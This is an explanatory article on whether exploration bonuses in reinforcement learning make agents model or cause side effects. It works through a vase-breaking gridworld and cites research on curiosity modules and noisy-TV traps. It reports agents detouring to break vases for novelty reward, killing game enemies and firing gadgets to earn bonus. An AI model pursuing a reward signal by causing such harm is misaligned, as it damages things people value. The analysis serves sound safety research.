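# Do exploration bonuses make reinforcement-learning agents model side effects?

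## What a task reward leaves out of an agent's model, and what a bonus adds

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, then receives a new state and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. The designer defines the job with a task reward, such as one point for reaching the exit of a maze. In many problems, these rewards are so rare that an agent acting at random hardly ever finds one. Researchers therefore often add an exploration bonus, an extra reward that the learning system itself computes and gives the agent for encountering something novel, surprising or informative.

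A task reward covers only what its designer thought to score. Any other change the agent causes is a side effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the standard example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase on the way. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and many other things in the room, and an objective that covers only the vase can leave the robot indifferent to the rest.

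If the task reward doesn't depend on a vase, an agent can do its task perfectly without learning what happens when a robot walks into one. An exploration bonus might change this, because a broken vase is new to the agent, but the same bonus would also reward the agent for breaking it. The bonus could therefore lead the agent to model harm, cause it, or both, depending on the details of how the agent works.

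### The parts of an agent

Murphy (2025) explains the standard vocabulary at length in *Reinforcement Learning*. A state, s, describes the situation. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses an action, a, in each state. The agent tries to maximize the sum of all future rewards, which are usually discounted. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. With γ slightly below 1, rewards far in the future still matter, but the agent prefers the shorter of two paths to the same reward. A policy's value function gives, for each state, the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent starts there and follows that policy.

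Model-free agents learn values or a policy directly from experience. Other agents also learn a world model, which predicts what follows from each action, and use it to plan or to train the policy on simulated experience. Steps in the real environment can be slow and expensive, and an agent with a world model can need fewer of them.

Planning by value rests on one small calculation, the Bellman update. Take any rough guess v at how good each state is. For a given policy, the update replaces the guess for state s with

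E[ r(s, a) + γ·v(s′) ],

the expected immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state s′. Repeat the update and the guesses converge on the policy's true values. An agent that does not know the environment's real rewards and transition probabilities can run the same calculation on the ones in its learned model.

### What a model may get wrong

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines how much of the world the model must get right for this to work. The definition uses a set Π of policies and a set V of functions, the guesses v above. Two models are value-equivalent with respect to Π and V if and only if they give the same Bellman update in every state for every policy in Π and every function in V. If a model is value-equivalent to the real environment, a planner that uses only those policies and functions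 can use the model just as well as the environment, whatever else the model gets wrong.

They then proved how the set of acceptable models changes with Π and V. Enlarging Π or V can only remove models from the set, and shrinking either can only add them. The true model always remains, provided that the learner can represent it. If Π and V include every policy and every function, the set contains only the true model, or is empty if the learner cannot represent it. If V instead contains only the function equal to zero everywhere, the update reduces to immediate reward, so the model must get the rewards right but may predict any next state.

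In a finite environment with |S| states, |A| actions and known rewards, an unconstrained transition model has (|S| − 1)·|S|·|A| free parameters. Grimm and colleagues showed that with m independent policies and k independent functions in V, the set of acceptable models has at most |S|·(|S||A| − mk) dimensions. Adding a function that is only a weighted sum of functions already in V rules out no more models.

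Engineers have a practical reason to use this slack. The same team fitted some models for value equivalence and others to predict state transitions as accurately as possible, using a navigation task, a catching game and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had limited capacity.

### A vase beside the path

As an example, an agent is in a room of 50 squares with a vase in it. The agent can move in four directions and always reaches the square it aims for. Reaching the goal square gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The state is a pair, (position, vase), and the vase is either intact or broken, so there are 100 states. The vase never slows the agent down or affects the reward.

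Let Π contain every policy, and let V contain every function that depends on position alone. A Bellman update then needs two things from a model: the reward, and where the agent will stand next. The vase enters neither. A model that keeps the vase intact for ever gives exactly the same updates as the real room, and so does a model that breaks it at random, or in effect one with no vase in it. Position-only functions are also enough to solve the task, because a planner that starts from one and always picks the best action never produces any other kind. (A policy that stopped to stare at broken vases would have values that depend on the vase, but no optimal plan needs such a policy.)

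An unconstrained model of this room has 99 × 100 × 4 = 39,600 free numbers. Fifty independent position-only functions and four policies, one per action, reduce the general bound to 20,000. Because moves in this room are certain, only 400 numbers remain free, one for each pair of state and action. Each is the probability that the vase is broken after that action. With the rewards known, the task therefore determines everything about this room except the side effect.

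*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version that requires only that a model give the right final values for the policies in Π. Suppose the state splits into two parts, x and y, and no policy in Π has a value that depends on y. Then a model is "free to assign arbitrary dynamics" to y. The vase's dynamics are reward-irrelevant in this sense as long as the policies in Π ignore it. A model that gives the right value for every policy also yields an optimal policy, even if its dynamics look odd. One such model of a four-room maze, picked at random, had many diagonal moves that the real maze forbids. MuZero, which plays chess, Go and Atari games with a learned model, trains on a loss that bounds this kind of value error for its current policy, under a mild smoothness assumption.

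Many models include the vase even when the task reward lets them omit it. Murphy separates world models that learn to predict observations from those that learn to predict other targets, such as reward or value. A model that predicts camera images is penalized for every wrong pixel, including those that show shards, regardless of the task reward. It still predicts small objects poorly, because predicting the background correctly reduces the error more than predicting a small moving object does. Whatever the training objective, a model can't learn how this vase breaks if its data contain nothing similar, and what the data contain depends on where the agent goes.

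### Paying for novelty

The simplest exploration bonus for a state falls as n, the number of visits to it, rises. The agent trains on the task reward plus β times the bonus, as in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019). The bonus is usually 1/√n, a form that comes from statistical confidence intervals. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown average payoffs. It keeps a confidence interval around each machine's average and plays the machine whose interval has the highest upper end. That machine either has a high average payoff or has a wide interval, which another play narrows. Such intervals shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of plays, and *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016)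 treats that quantity as fundamental to most of the theory of exploration.

Strehl and Littman extended the idea to states and actions with an algorithm, MBIE-EB, that adds β/√n to the reward of each state–action pair, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that pair. They proved that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the algorithm does noticeably worse than the optimal policy for the task reward is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. The bonus is meant to help the agent do the task. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, interpret such counts as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data would remove.

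Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so researchers replace visit counts with a pseudo-count. A density model assigns each image a probability ρ, which rises to ρ′ after the same image is observed once more, and the pseudo-count is about ρ/(ρ′ − ρ). The pseudo-count is 1 if the probability doubles and 100 if it rises by one per cent. A density model that treats a few shards on the carpet as noise will give the image a high pseudo-count and therefore almost no bonus. Even a novelty bonus therefore covers the broken vase only if some module measures the change as new.

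In the 50-square room exact counting works. Pay β/√n for the state that the agent enters at step 5, with the present visit included in n, and nothing at other steps, which keeps the sums short. Two routes compete. The clear route reaches the goal at step 10. The vase route runs through the vase and reaches the goal at step 12. At step 5 the clear route's state is on its hundredth visit. The vase route puts the agent on an equally familiar square, one where it has stood 99 times before with the vase intact, but the pair of that square and a broken vase is on its first visit. With γ = 0.99 the discounted totals are:

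Clear route: 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99⁵ × β/√100 = 0.9044 + 0.0951β

Vase route: 0.99¹² + 0.99⁵ × β/√1 = 0.8864 + 0.9510β

The clear route earns 0.0180, or two per cent, more task reward than the vase route. The bonus is larger on the vase route by 0.8559β, so the agent detours to break the vase whenever β exceeds 0.0180/0.8559, about 0.021.

Now set β at 0.05 and let the simulator mend the vase after each episode while the counts carry over.

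| Visit to the broken-vase state | Bonus there | Vase route total | Clear route total | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0500 | 0.9339 | 0.9091 | Vase |
| 2nd | 0.0354 | 0.9200 | 0.9091 | Vase |
| 3rd | 0.0289 | 0.9138 | 0.9091 | Vase |
| 4th | 0.0250 | 0.9102 | 0.9091 | Vase |
| 5th | 0.0224 | 0.9076 | 0.9091 | Clear |

After breaking four vases, the agent keeps to the clear route. That route's own bonus shrinks as the agent uses it, and when the count there reaches 212, a fifth detour becomes worthwhile. A sixth becomes worthwhile at 1,130. There is never a seventh, because by then the bonus for the broken vase is too small to make up for the two lost steps, even when the clear route has no bonus left.

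These numbers depend on the bonus design. The maximum number of detours grows with the square of β, so a β of 0.5 would allow around 700. Replacing β/√n with β/n allows two detours at β = 0.05. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) lists another common rule, which gives a bonus of 1 the first time the agent visits a state and 0 afterwards, and under that rule the agent breaks the vase exactly once.

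### The vase enters the value, with the wrong sign

With the bonus, a model without the vase is no longer value-equivalent. It treats both step-5 squares as equally familiar, so it predicts a total of 0.8911 for the vase route, while the true total on the first visit is 0.9339. In Grimm and colleagues' terms, the bonus adds functions to V that depend on the vase, which rules out every model that ignores the vase.

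That pressure fades because the bonus shrinks as the counts grow, and the error from leaving the vase out of the model shrinks with it. Caron and colleagues argue that a good bonus ought to fade to zero once the agent understands the local dynamics, since a persistent bonus biases the trained policy away from the task. This is sound advice for the task, but such a bonus removes the incentive to model the vase at about the time the agent has finished learning how the vase breaks. A model with spare capacity may still retain that knowledge, but there is little reason to retain it when capacity is limited enough to make value equivalence attractive.

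The calculation also includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so only the two-step delay deters the agent. If the routes were equally long, any β above zero would make the agent take the route through the vase. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of the example in which the vase stands on the shortest path, and an agent trying to reach its goal quickly breaks it even without a bonus.

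Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the task reward, whereas an exploration bonus adds to it. The penalty is β times a measure of how far the agent's action has moved the world from a baseline. The measure they favour, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state, compared with having done nothing on that step. In the 50-square room, breaking the vase puts 50 of the 100 states permanently out of reach, so the measure is 0.5 if reaching a state late counts as much as reaching it early. With β at about 0.052, the penalty for breaking the vase would equal the reward lost by taking the first detour in the table.

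The measure has to be chosen carefully. Krakovna and colleagues show that a cruder penalty, for making the baseline state unreachable, is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. A penalty for any departure from the starting state gives an agent in a sushi restaurant a reason to snatch a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. Any of these penalties also works only if the agent's state includes the vase, because breaking a vase that the model omits doesn't change the penalty.

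*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives side effects negative value for a different reason. People may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment, and a broken vase rules out every task that needs the vase. Reward for possible future tasks and a novelty bonus both make the vase affect value, so a value-equivalent model has to include it. But the future-task reward makes the broken vase worth less than the intact one, while a novelty bonus makes it worth more until the novelty wears off.

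A designer can also keep the harm out of the reward and measure it separately. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a room where the agent must push a box aside to reach its goal. The reward covers only the goal. A separate performance score takes that reward and subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall or 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent cannot retrieve it in either case.

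### Rooms that reset and rooms that do not

The table applies only if the vase is restored after each breakage. In a simulator it is, so four breakages do little harm and provide data on how vases break. In a real room, only the first row applies, because the vase stays broken and the bonus declines too late to protect it.

Strehl and Littman note that some earlier proofs assumed the learner could reset to a fixed starting state, which is a stronger assumption than the standard problem allows. Without resets, the first action might lead permanently into either a high-reward or a low-reward region, and discounting makes it impossible to recover from early mistakes. They therefore count the steps on which the agent's policy falls short of the best policy *from the agent's current state*. This is a fair way to judge a learner that cannot know better at the start, but it also means that an irreversible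 mistake stops counting once the agent has made it. After an agent breaks a vase, for example, its policy is compared only with the best policy available now that the vase is broken.

An agent that counts states has another reason to make permanent changes. If the bonus applies at every step instead of only at step 5, the agent earns little from the room once it has walked over all 50 squares many times. Breaking the vase makes all 50 squares new again, because (position, broken) is a different state from (position, intact). With ten vases there are 1,024 combinations of intact and broken, each with its own set of squares, and only one combination has every vase intact. An agent that tries to visit every state must therefore spend almost all its time among broken vases. If the room does not reset, the agent can never return to the intact room to check anything about it.

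### Data, predictor and policy

The claim that a bonus makes an agent "learn about" side effects can mean that the agent gathers data about them, that a module encodes what the data show, or that the policy uses what the module encodes. An agent can easily gather data that the module doesn't encode, or encode information that the policy doesn't use.

Consider a model-free agent that receives the bonus and keeps a table of visit counts. After four detours, its data contain four breakages. The count table has an entry for the broken-vase state but doesn't record which action leads there. The agent's value estimates reflect the reward from the vase route, and its policy acts on them. The agent has learned a habit that breaks the vase, but no part of it predicts that the vase will break.

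Strehl and Littman's MBIE, the algorithm of which MBIE-EB is a variation, records how often each next state followed each state and action. It turns those counts into estimated transition probabilities and chooses actions by solving the resulting model. Every action starts at the highest value any policy could have, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The agent therefore walks into the vase, since it has never tried doing so. After one breakage, the model contains the right prediction and the policy plans with it. The model cannot predict the breakage any earlier, because it keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, and nothing learned about one state carries over to another. A neural network might generalise from a broken cup to an unbroken vase and predict the damage in advance, but that depends on the network and its training data.

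Prediction-error curiosity is one intermediate design. It rewards the agent for its own model's errors, so there is a predictor, and it trains on whatever the agent's actions produce. But the policy may receive only the size of the error, not the prediction itself.

### Foreseeable harm and reachable harm

Harm is foreseeable when a model predicts it before the agent acts and either the agent's policy or a human overseer can use the prediction. The prediction counts as a prediction of *harm* only if something also assigns the outcome a negative value, such as a penalty, a cost signal (a second number, separate from reward, that marks outcomes as harmful) or the overseer's own judgement. Without that negative value, a planner with a perfect model of a vase will use the model to find the quickest way to break it, as long as breaking it yields a bonus.

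Reachable harm requires much less. The agent only has to visit the harmful state or have learned the skill to bring it about, and no part of the system has to predict the state or rate it as bad. This is narrower than reachability as Krakovna and colleagues define it, which is how soon the best possible policy could get from one state to another. By their measure, the broken vase is reachable from the start for any agent in the room, even one that always takes the clear route. Reachable harm depends on what the particular agent does or has learned to do. The model-free agent in the example meets this condition after its first detour, and may still meet it when the bonus is close to zero, because a policy can keep a skill after the reward for it has gone.

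## Curiosity about the agent's own actions: the Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Prediction-error curiosity gives an agent a bonus equal to the size of its error in forecasting the result of each action, so unlike a visit count, it needs a predictor. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and its best-known deep-learning form is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, designed it for agents that see the world only through images.

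Pathak and colleagues use the example of leaves moving in a breeze to show the problem with predicting the images themselves. The position of each leaf is very hard to predict, so the error stays high and the agent keeps earning a bonus for watching a tree. The researchers therefore wanted the agent to predict a small set of features instead, and had to decide what those features should cover.

They sort the causes of change in an agent's observations into three classes:

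- things the agent controls
- things it cannot control but that can affect it, such as a car with another driver
- things that do neither, such as the leaves

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module's features are meant to cover the agent's own effects and things that can affect the agent, such as another car, but not things unrelated to the agent, such as moving leaves. A side effect is something the agent causes, so by this reasoning the features should cover a vase the agent breaks. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes the method as capturing "only the controllable aspects of the environment", which would exclude the other car.

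### How the module computes the bonus

An encoder, φ, turns the last four video frames into 288 numbers, the features. Two further networks work with them.

The inverse model receives the features before and after a step, φ(s) and φ(s′), and outputs a probability for each action the agent might have taken. Its loss, L_I, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real action. The forward model receives φ(s) and the action, and predicts the next features, φ̂(s′). Its loss is half the squared error:

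L_F = ½ ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The bonus is the same error multiplied by a scaling factor η, that is, (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖². The policy trains on the sum of this bonus and any task reward. Training the whole agent means minimizing

−λ·E[sum of rewards] + (1 − β)·L_I + β·L_F,

with λ at 0.1 and β at 0.2. (This β balances the two models and has nothing to do with the bonus weight β used for visit counts.)

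*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) points out that only the inverse loss trains ICM's encoder, and the forward model has to work with the resulting features. This makes sense because an encoder trained on the forward loss alone could give every image the same features, which would make prediction perfect but useless.

### A vase that the features can leave out

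In the 50-square room, the inverse model predicts which move led from one observation to the next. The agent's change of position is always enough to identify the move, even on the step that breaks the vase. Features that record only position can therefore bring the inverse loss to zero, and recording the vase as well can't lower it further.

With position-only features, the forward model soon predicts every step correctly and the bonus disappears. Breaking the vase for the first time earns no bonus, because the model correctly predicts the features that follow. Now suppose the encoder happens to keep one more number, 0 for an intact vase and 1 for a broken one. The inverse loss is still zero, but a forward model trained only on intact vases will predict 0 when the true value is 1, so the agent gets a bonus of η/2. If every other step is already predictable, this bonus makes the agent take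 the longer route through the vase whenever η exceeds about 0.038.

The inverse loss does not favour either encoder, so whether the encoder includes the vase depends on the network, its starting weights and its data. If the encoder leaves the vase out, the agent has no special reason to break it, but will also walk through it, and no part of the module will register the damage. If the encoder includes the vase, the forward model can learn how vases break, but the agent gets a bonus for breaking them to provide the examples.

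This argument is based on the loss function, and Pathak and colleagues did not test it. It also depends on which actions the agent has. If a robot's arm is outside the camera's view, a moving vase may be the only visible sign that the arm has swung, and the inverse model then needs information about the vase to infer the action. The omission matters beyond ICM because researchers later compared inverse-model features with others across 54 environments and built impact bonuses on them.

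Ivashkov and colleagues provide some evidence from an encoder they trained on inverse and forward losses together. In one test of what its features retained, each action moved both dots in an image by the same amount. The features varied along only two dimensions, enough to record the position of one dot or the average position of both. If the dots start in unrelated positions, as the sampling procedure implies, two dimensions cannot record both positions. A vase that breaks when the robot moves is like the second dot, because the robot's own movement is enough to identify the action.

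They also varied the actions while keeping the scene the same, a triangle that moved and turned on the screen. After the features were learned, they trained a decoder to redraw the image from them. When the actions controlled only the triangle's movement and it turned at random, the decoder drew a blurred blob in the right place. When the actions also controlled its rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle.

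Their closest test of a side effect is Push-T, a task in which a dot pushes a T-shaped block. A linear readout of the inverse-trained features accounted for 99% of the variance in the dot's position but only 66% of the variance in the block's orientation. When a rule for spreading features out evenly replaced the inverse loss, the same readout accounted for 93% of the variance in orientation. The inverse-trained features had lost only part of this information, since a small neural network could recover 88% of the orientation from them. They also kept almost all the information about the block's position, perhaps because contact with the block affects how the dot moves. ICM's encoder is not trained on the forward loss, so it might retain more or less than these features did.

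### Things that affect the agent but that it cannot control

There is even less reason to expect the features to include the other driver's car. Pathak and colleagues want them to include it, but write that the encoder has no incentive to record anything the agent's actions do not influence. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, tested this problem in a game where a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained an encoder on an inverse objective using 50,000 random steps, froze it, and trained a policy on its features. The features recorded the fruit's position poorly, and the policy learned more slowly and scored lower than one using features from a forward objective.

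They also proved that features can identify every action and still merge two states that call for different actions. This can happen even when the features must also predict the immediate reward. Their forward objective, which maximizes the information that the current features and action carry about the next features, preserves enough for the best policy under any reward function, which would include one that penalizes broken vases.

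Low prediction error alone doesn't give the same assurance. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that, for some linear systems, features can be well spread out and predict their own next values perfectly while leaving out everything unstable about the system. A controller using those features could not stabilize the system.

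### Effects that arrive later

ICM's inverse model compares observations one step apart, so it has even less reason to record effects that take time. Suppose that an action a turns a valve and the open valve gradually floods a floor. Let v be the valve's opening and w the depth of the water:

v′ = v + a

w′ = w + v

A one-step inverse model recovers the action as v′ − v without using the water. Over two steps, the change in the valve gives only the sum of the two actions, so the model must also use the water to recover the first action: a₀ = w₂ − w₀ − 2v₀.

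Toso and colleagues proved a general version for linear systems. If the actions in the data vary enough, and an inverse model recovers every action in a stretch of H steps from the first and last features alone, then the encoder cannot erase any direction of change that the actions can produce within H steps. When H is 1, the guarantee covers only immediate effects. The guarantee also allows the encoder to omit the vase. If every action shifts the agent and a second object together, the agent can produce change only in that joint direction, and an encoder that records the agent alone does not erase it.

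With a longer gap between the two states, recording even the vase can improve the inverse model's predictions. Suppose an agent moving at random starts just west of an intact vase, with free squares on its other sides, and is back where it started two steps later. Its position is the same whichever of the four directions it went first, but the vase is broken if it went east first and intact otherwise. Recording the vase therefore lowers the expected inverse loss from ln 4, about 1.39, to ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82.

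Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, built an algorithm on this principle. It predicts the first action from the current observation and a later one, while limiting how much information the features can hold. On a real robot arm with nine positions, the multi-step features separated all nine, while one-step inverse features merged the centre-left, centre and centre-right positions. Lamb and colleagues also proved that the method finds the complete state the agent controls, assuming the agent can get from any such state to any other. As they acknowledge, this assumption excludes irreversible changes, so the proof does not cover a vase that stays broken.

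*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) showed that Lamb and colleagues' method can fail even when every change is reversible. The method looks D steps ahead, where D is the greatest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. This can be too few, and the safe number is 2D² + D, or 21 steps when D is 3. If the environment runs in a fixed cycle, there may be no number of steps that is enough. Levine and colleagues restored the guarantee by combining the longer look-ahead with a forward model whose loss also trains the encoder. ICM has a forward model too, but its error does not train the encoder, so it cannot correct the features in this way.

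The practical difference between one-step and multi-step models may be small in simple settings. *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (2023) reports little difference between them in three control environments without outside noise. But those features were meant to help an agent imitate demonstrated tasks, which they can do well without recording objects that the tasks ignore.

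### What the curious agents learned to do

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in VizDoom, a research version of the game Doom. The agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms. It received a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and each episode lasted at most 2,100 steps. The agent learned its policy with an algorithm called A3C. They compared ICM with A3C without a bonus and with a version of the module that predicted pixels instead of features. They ran each method three times.

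| Setting | Shortest route to the vest | No bonus | Pixel-error bonus | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 270 steps | Failed | Solved | Solved |
| Sparse reward, 40% of the image replaced by noise | 270 steps | Not reported | Struggled | Solved |
| Very sparse reward | 350 steps | Failed | Failed | Perfect score in 66% of runs |

The 66% success rate in the hardest setting is encouraging but weak evidence, because it represents two successes in three runs. The agents did need an informative bonus. When Pathak and colleagues replaced it with random numbers in the sparse setting, no agent reached the vest.

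The noise test supports the claim that inverse features can leave out irrelevant changes, at least when the noise fills a fixed part of the image and the agent cannot influence it. Moving distractions can be harder to leave out. In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) added two moving rectangles at the edge of the image in a task with a thin robot arm. The success rate of Ivashkov and colleagues' model fell from 66% to 10%, and its features stopped showing the arm at all. ICM avoids one cause of such failures, since its encoder is not trained to make the forward model's predictions easier. Byrd and colleagues reached 48% by splitting the features into a part that must reveal the action and a part that must not. This split assumes that uncontrollable things never affect controllable ones, so it does not cover cases like the other driver's car, which the agent cannot control but which can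 affect it.

In Super Mario Bros., Pathak and colleagues gave the agent no game reward. It still crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill and dodge enemies, though nothing rewarded it for either. They suggest that an agent that dies early sees only a small, familiar part of the game and so earns little bonus. Killing an enemy lets it continue to places it has not seen.

This is a clear case of reachable harm. The agent learned to kill enemies because killing them helped it reach new scenery, and its bonus had no term for what happened to them. The same incentive discouraged the agent from dying, but only because dying stopped it from reaching anything new. It didn't teach the agent to get past a pit 38% of the way through the level, which required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that fell in received no sign that there was anything to explore on the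 other side.

Skills learned from curiosity can carry over to new maps and levels. A VizDoom agent that had explored one map purely from curiosity learned the very sparse-reward task on a different map faster than an agent starting from scratch. The Mario policy trained on the first level also covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training. After more curiosity training on the third level, however, the average fell to 97.5. The agent could not get past a certain point and was already familiar with everything before it, so it received almost no bonus and its policy gradually deteriorated. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) describes vanishing rewards as a general weakness of prediction-error and novelty bonuses.

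### What reaches the policy

Even if the forward model learns that walking into a vase breaks it, the policy does not receive that prediction. In Pathak and colleagues' agent, the policy has its own image-processing layers and memory. As Ivashkov and colleagues emphasize, ICM uses its encoder only to compute the bonus, which is a single number. The agent gets that number after acting, since the module needs the next observation to measure the prediction error. The policy can learn from the bonus that a certain kind of action tends to be rewarded, but it cannot use the forward model to predict what the action will do.

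The policy's own network may still learn to recognize vases or enemies. It estimates future reward, including the bonus, so training encourages it to represent anything that helps predict the bonus. That includes an enemy that blocks the way to new scenery, but not a vase that earns no bonus and blocks nothing, even if the curiosity module represents the vase.

A designer could connect the two parts. Pathak and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used similar pairs of forward and inverse models to plan sequences of actions. Ivashkov and colleagues use their models to simulate candidate actions and choose those that bring the predicted features closest to a goal. *EnvRL* (2026) instead trains the agent's own parameters to predict the next state and identify past actions. Because the parameters are shared, this knowledge can influence the agent's decisions, but the agent does not necessarily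 use it to avoid harm.

A human overseer could also run ICM's forward model before the agent acts. The output would be 288 unlabeled numbers, so the overseer would need a decoder to turn them into a picture or a description, and would then have to judge whether the predicted outcome was harmful. In the triangle experiment, such a decoder could redraw only what the features had kept. It would show a broken vase only if the encoder had recorded the vase.

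## The noisy TV: when unpredictability is mistaken for something to learn

Prediction-error curiosity depends on errors that shrink with practice. If an action's outcome is random, the model keeps making errors however often the agent repeats the action, so the agent keeps earning the bonus. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television whose picture changes at random.

In 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an agent with an error-based bonus. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, warned that such an agent will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, although its model cannot improve there. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, compares an agent in front of a screen of white noise with one that always stays in the dark.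 Neither agent has anything to learn, because the noise is completely unpredictable and the darkness is completely predictable.

### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested how far prediction error alone could take an agent. They removed the task reward from 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated-robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes. The bonus was the surprisal of the next observation's features,

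−log p(φ(x′) | x, a),

which is large when the model gave the actual outcome a low probability. If the model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess, the surprisal is just the squared error, rescaled and shifted by a constant. The bonus is then the same as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, except that the researchers could vary the features φ.

Burda and colleagues compared four kinds of features. Pixels are the raw image. Random features come from a neural network that keeps its random starting weights. Inverse dynamics features are the kind the Intrinsic Curiosity Module uses. Autoencoder features come from a network trained to compress an image and redraw it. They wanted features to be stable during training, compact enough to predict easily, and sufficient, meaning they contain all the important information.

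| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Inverse dynamics | No | Yes | Maybe |
| Autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes |

Sufficiency matters most for side effects, because a side effect earns no bonus if the features omit it. But pixels performed badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the prediction error. The autoencoder's features were somewhat unstable. Burda and colleagues therefore ran most of their experiments with random and inverse dynamics features, the two kinds that might omit something important.

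These agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with inverse dynamics features and in 70% with random features. The researchers used the score only to evaluate the agents. They also hid the end of each episode, since an agent that collects a positive reward at every step could otherwise learn to stay alive just to collect more. They attributed the agents' success to game design, because designers lay out games so that seeking new things leads to progress. Curiosity worked less well in games not designed this way, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play.

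A high score doesn't show what else the agents changed. In two-player Pong, where curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the Atari emulator, which began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the agents' actions. Nobody had rewarded the agents for long rallies or for breaking the emulator.

### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues did not see the noisy-TV problem in the games, so they built a test for it. The agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the farthest room. It never found the goal with the task reward alone, but with a curiosity bonus added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds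 of features, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

Inverse dynamics features had worked despite noise in VizDoom, but the agent could not influence that noise. In the maze, changing the channel and doing nothing both leave the agent in the same place, facing the same way. The inverse model can distinguish these two actions only from the TV screen, so training encourages its features to include information about the screen.

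Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, found a larger effect in MountainCar, a task in which an agent drives a car in a valley. They added an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. To measure exploration, they divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions. An agent with inverse dynamics features visited 91% of these regions without the added action, but only 13% with it.

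An agent with a perfect model is still drawn to the television. If there are ten equally likely channels, a perfect model gives each a probability of 1/10, and the agent earns a surprisal of ln 10, about 2.3, each time it changes the channel. In general, the expected surprisal under a perfect model equals the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its randomness. An agent that knows its environment perfectly therefore seeks the most random outcome it can bring about. If it can generate randomness itself, it can collect the bonus without going anywhere or learning anything.

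An agent can produce randomness by breaking things. Suppose the vase in the 50-square room always breaks when the agent walks into it, but the shards scatter randomly. The features record whether each of eight nearby squares has a shard, which happens with probability ½ for each square. The model's best prediction is ½ for every square, which gives a squared error of 8 × ¼ = 2 and a bonus of (η/2) × 2 = η. If everything else is predictable and the simulator mends the vase after each episode, the agent takes the longer route through the vase whenever η exceeds about 0.019. It then breaks the vase in every episode for as long as training continues, whereas with a count-based bonus of β = 0.05 it broke the vase at most six times.

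*Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes a similar habit in an agent using the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. The agent had to search a 3D maze and also carried a laser-like gadget that it did not need. It kept firing the gadget at the walls instead of searching. The marks on the wall were predictable in theory, but too complicated for the agent's model to predict. The accompanying paper, *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018), describes the agent as "creating interesting pictures for itself".

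Savinov and colleagues avoided the problem by using a bonus that doesn't rely on prediction. Their agent remembers what it has seen during the episode and earns a bonus only for observations that seem more than a few steps away from anything in memory. Shooting a wall changes the view in a single step, so it earns little. In mazes with very sparse rewards, this agent reached the goal at least twice as often as the one using the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. A vase also breaks in a single step, so the bonus gives the agent little reason to break it. But the agent doesn't learn to predict the breakage either, and the bonus doesn't depend on whether the agent can undo what it has done.

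### Four reasons for a wrong prediction

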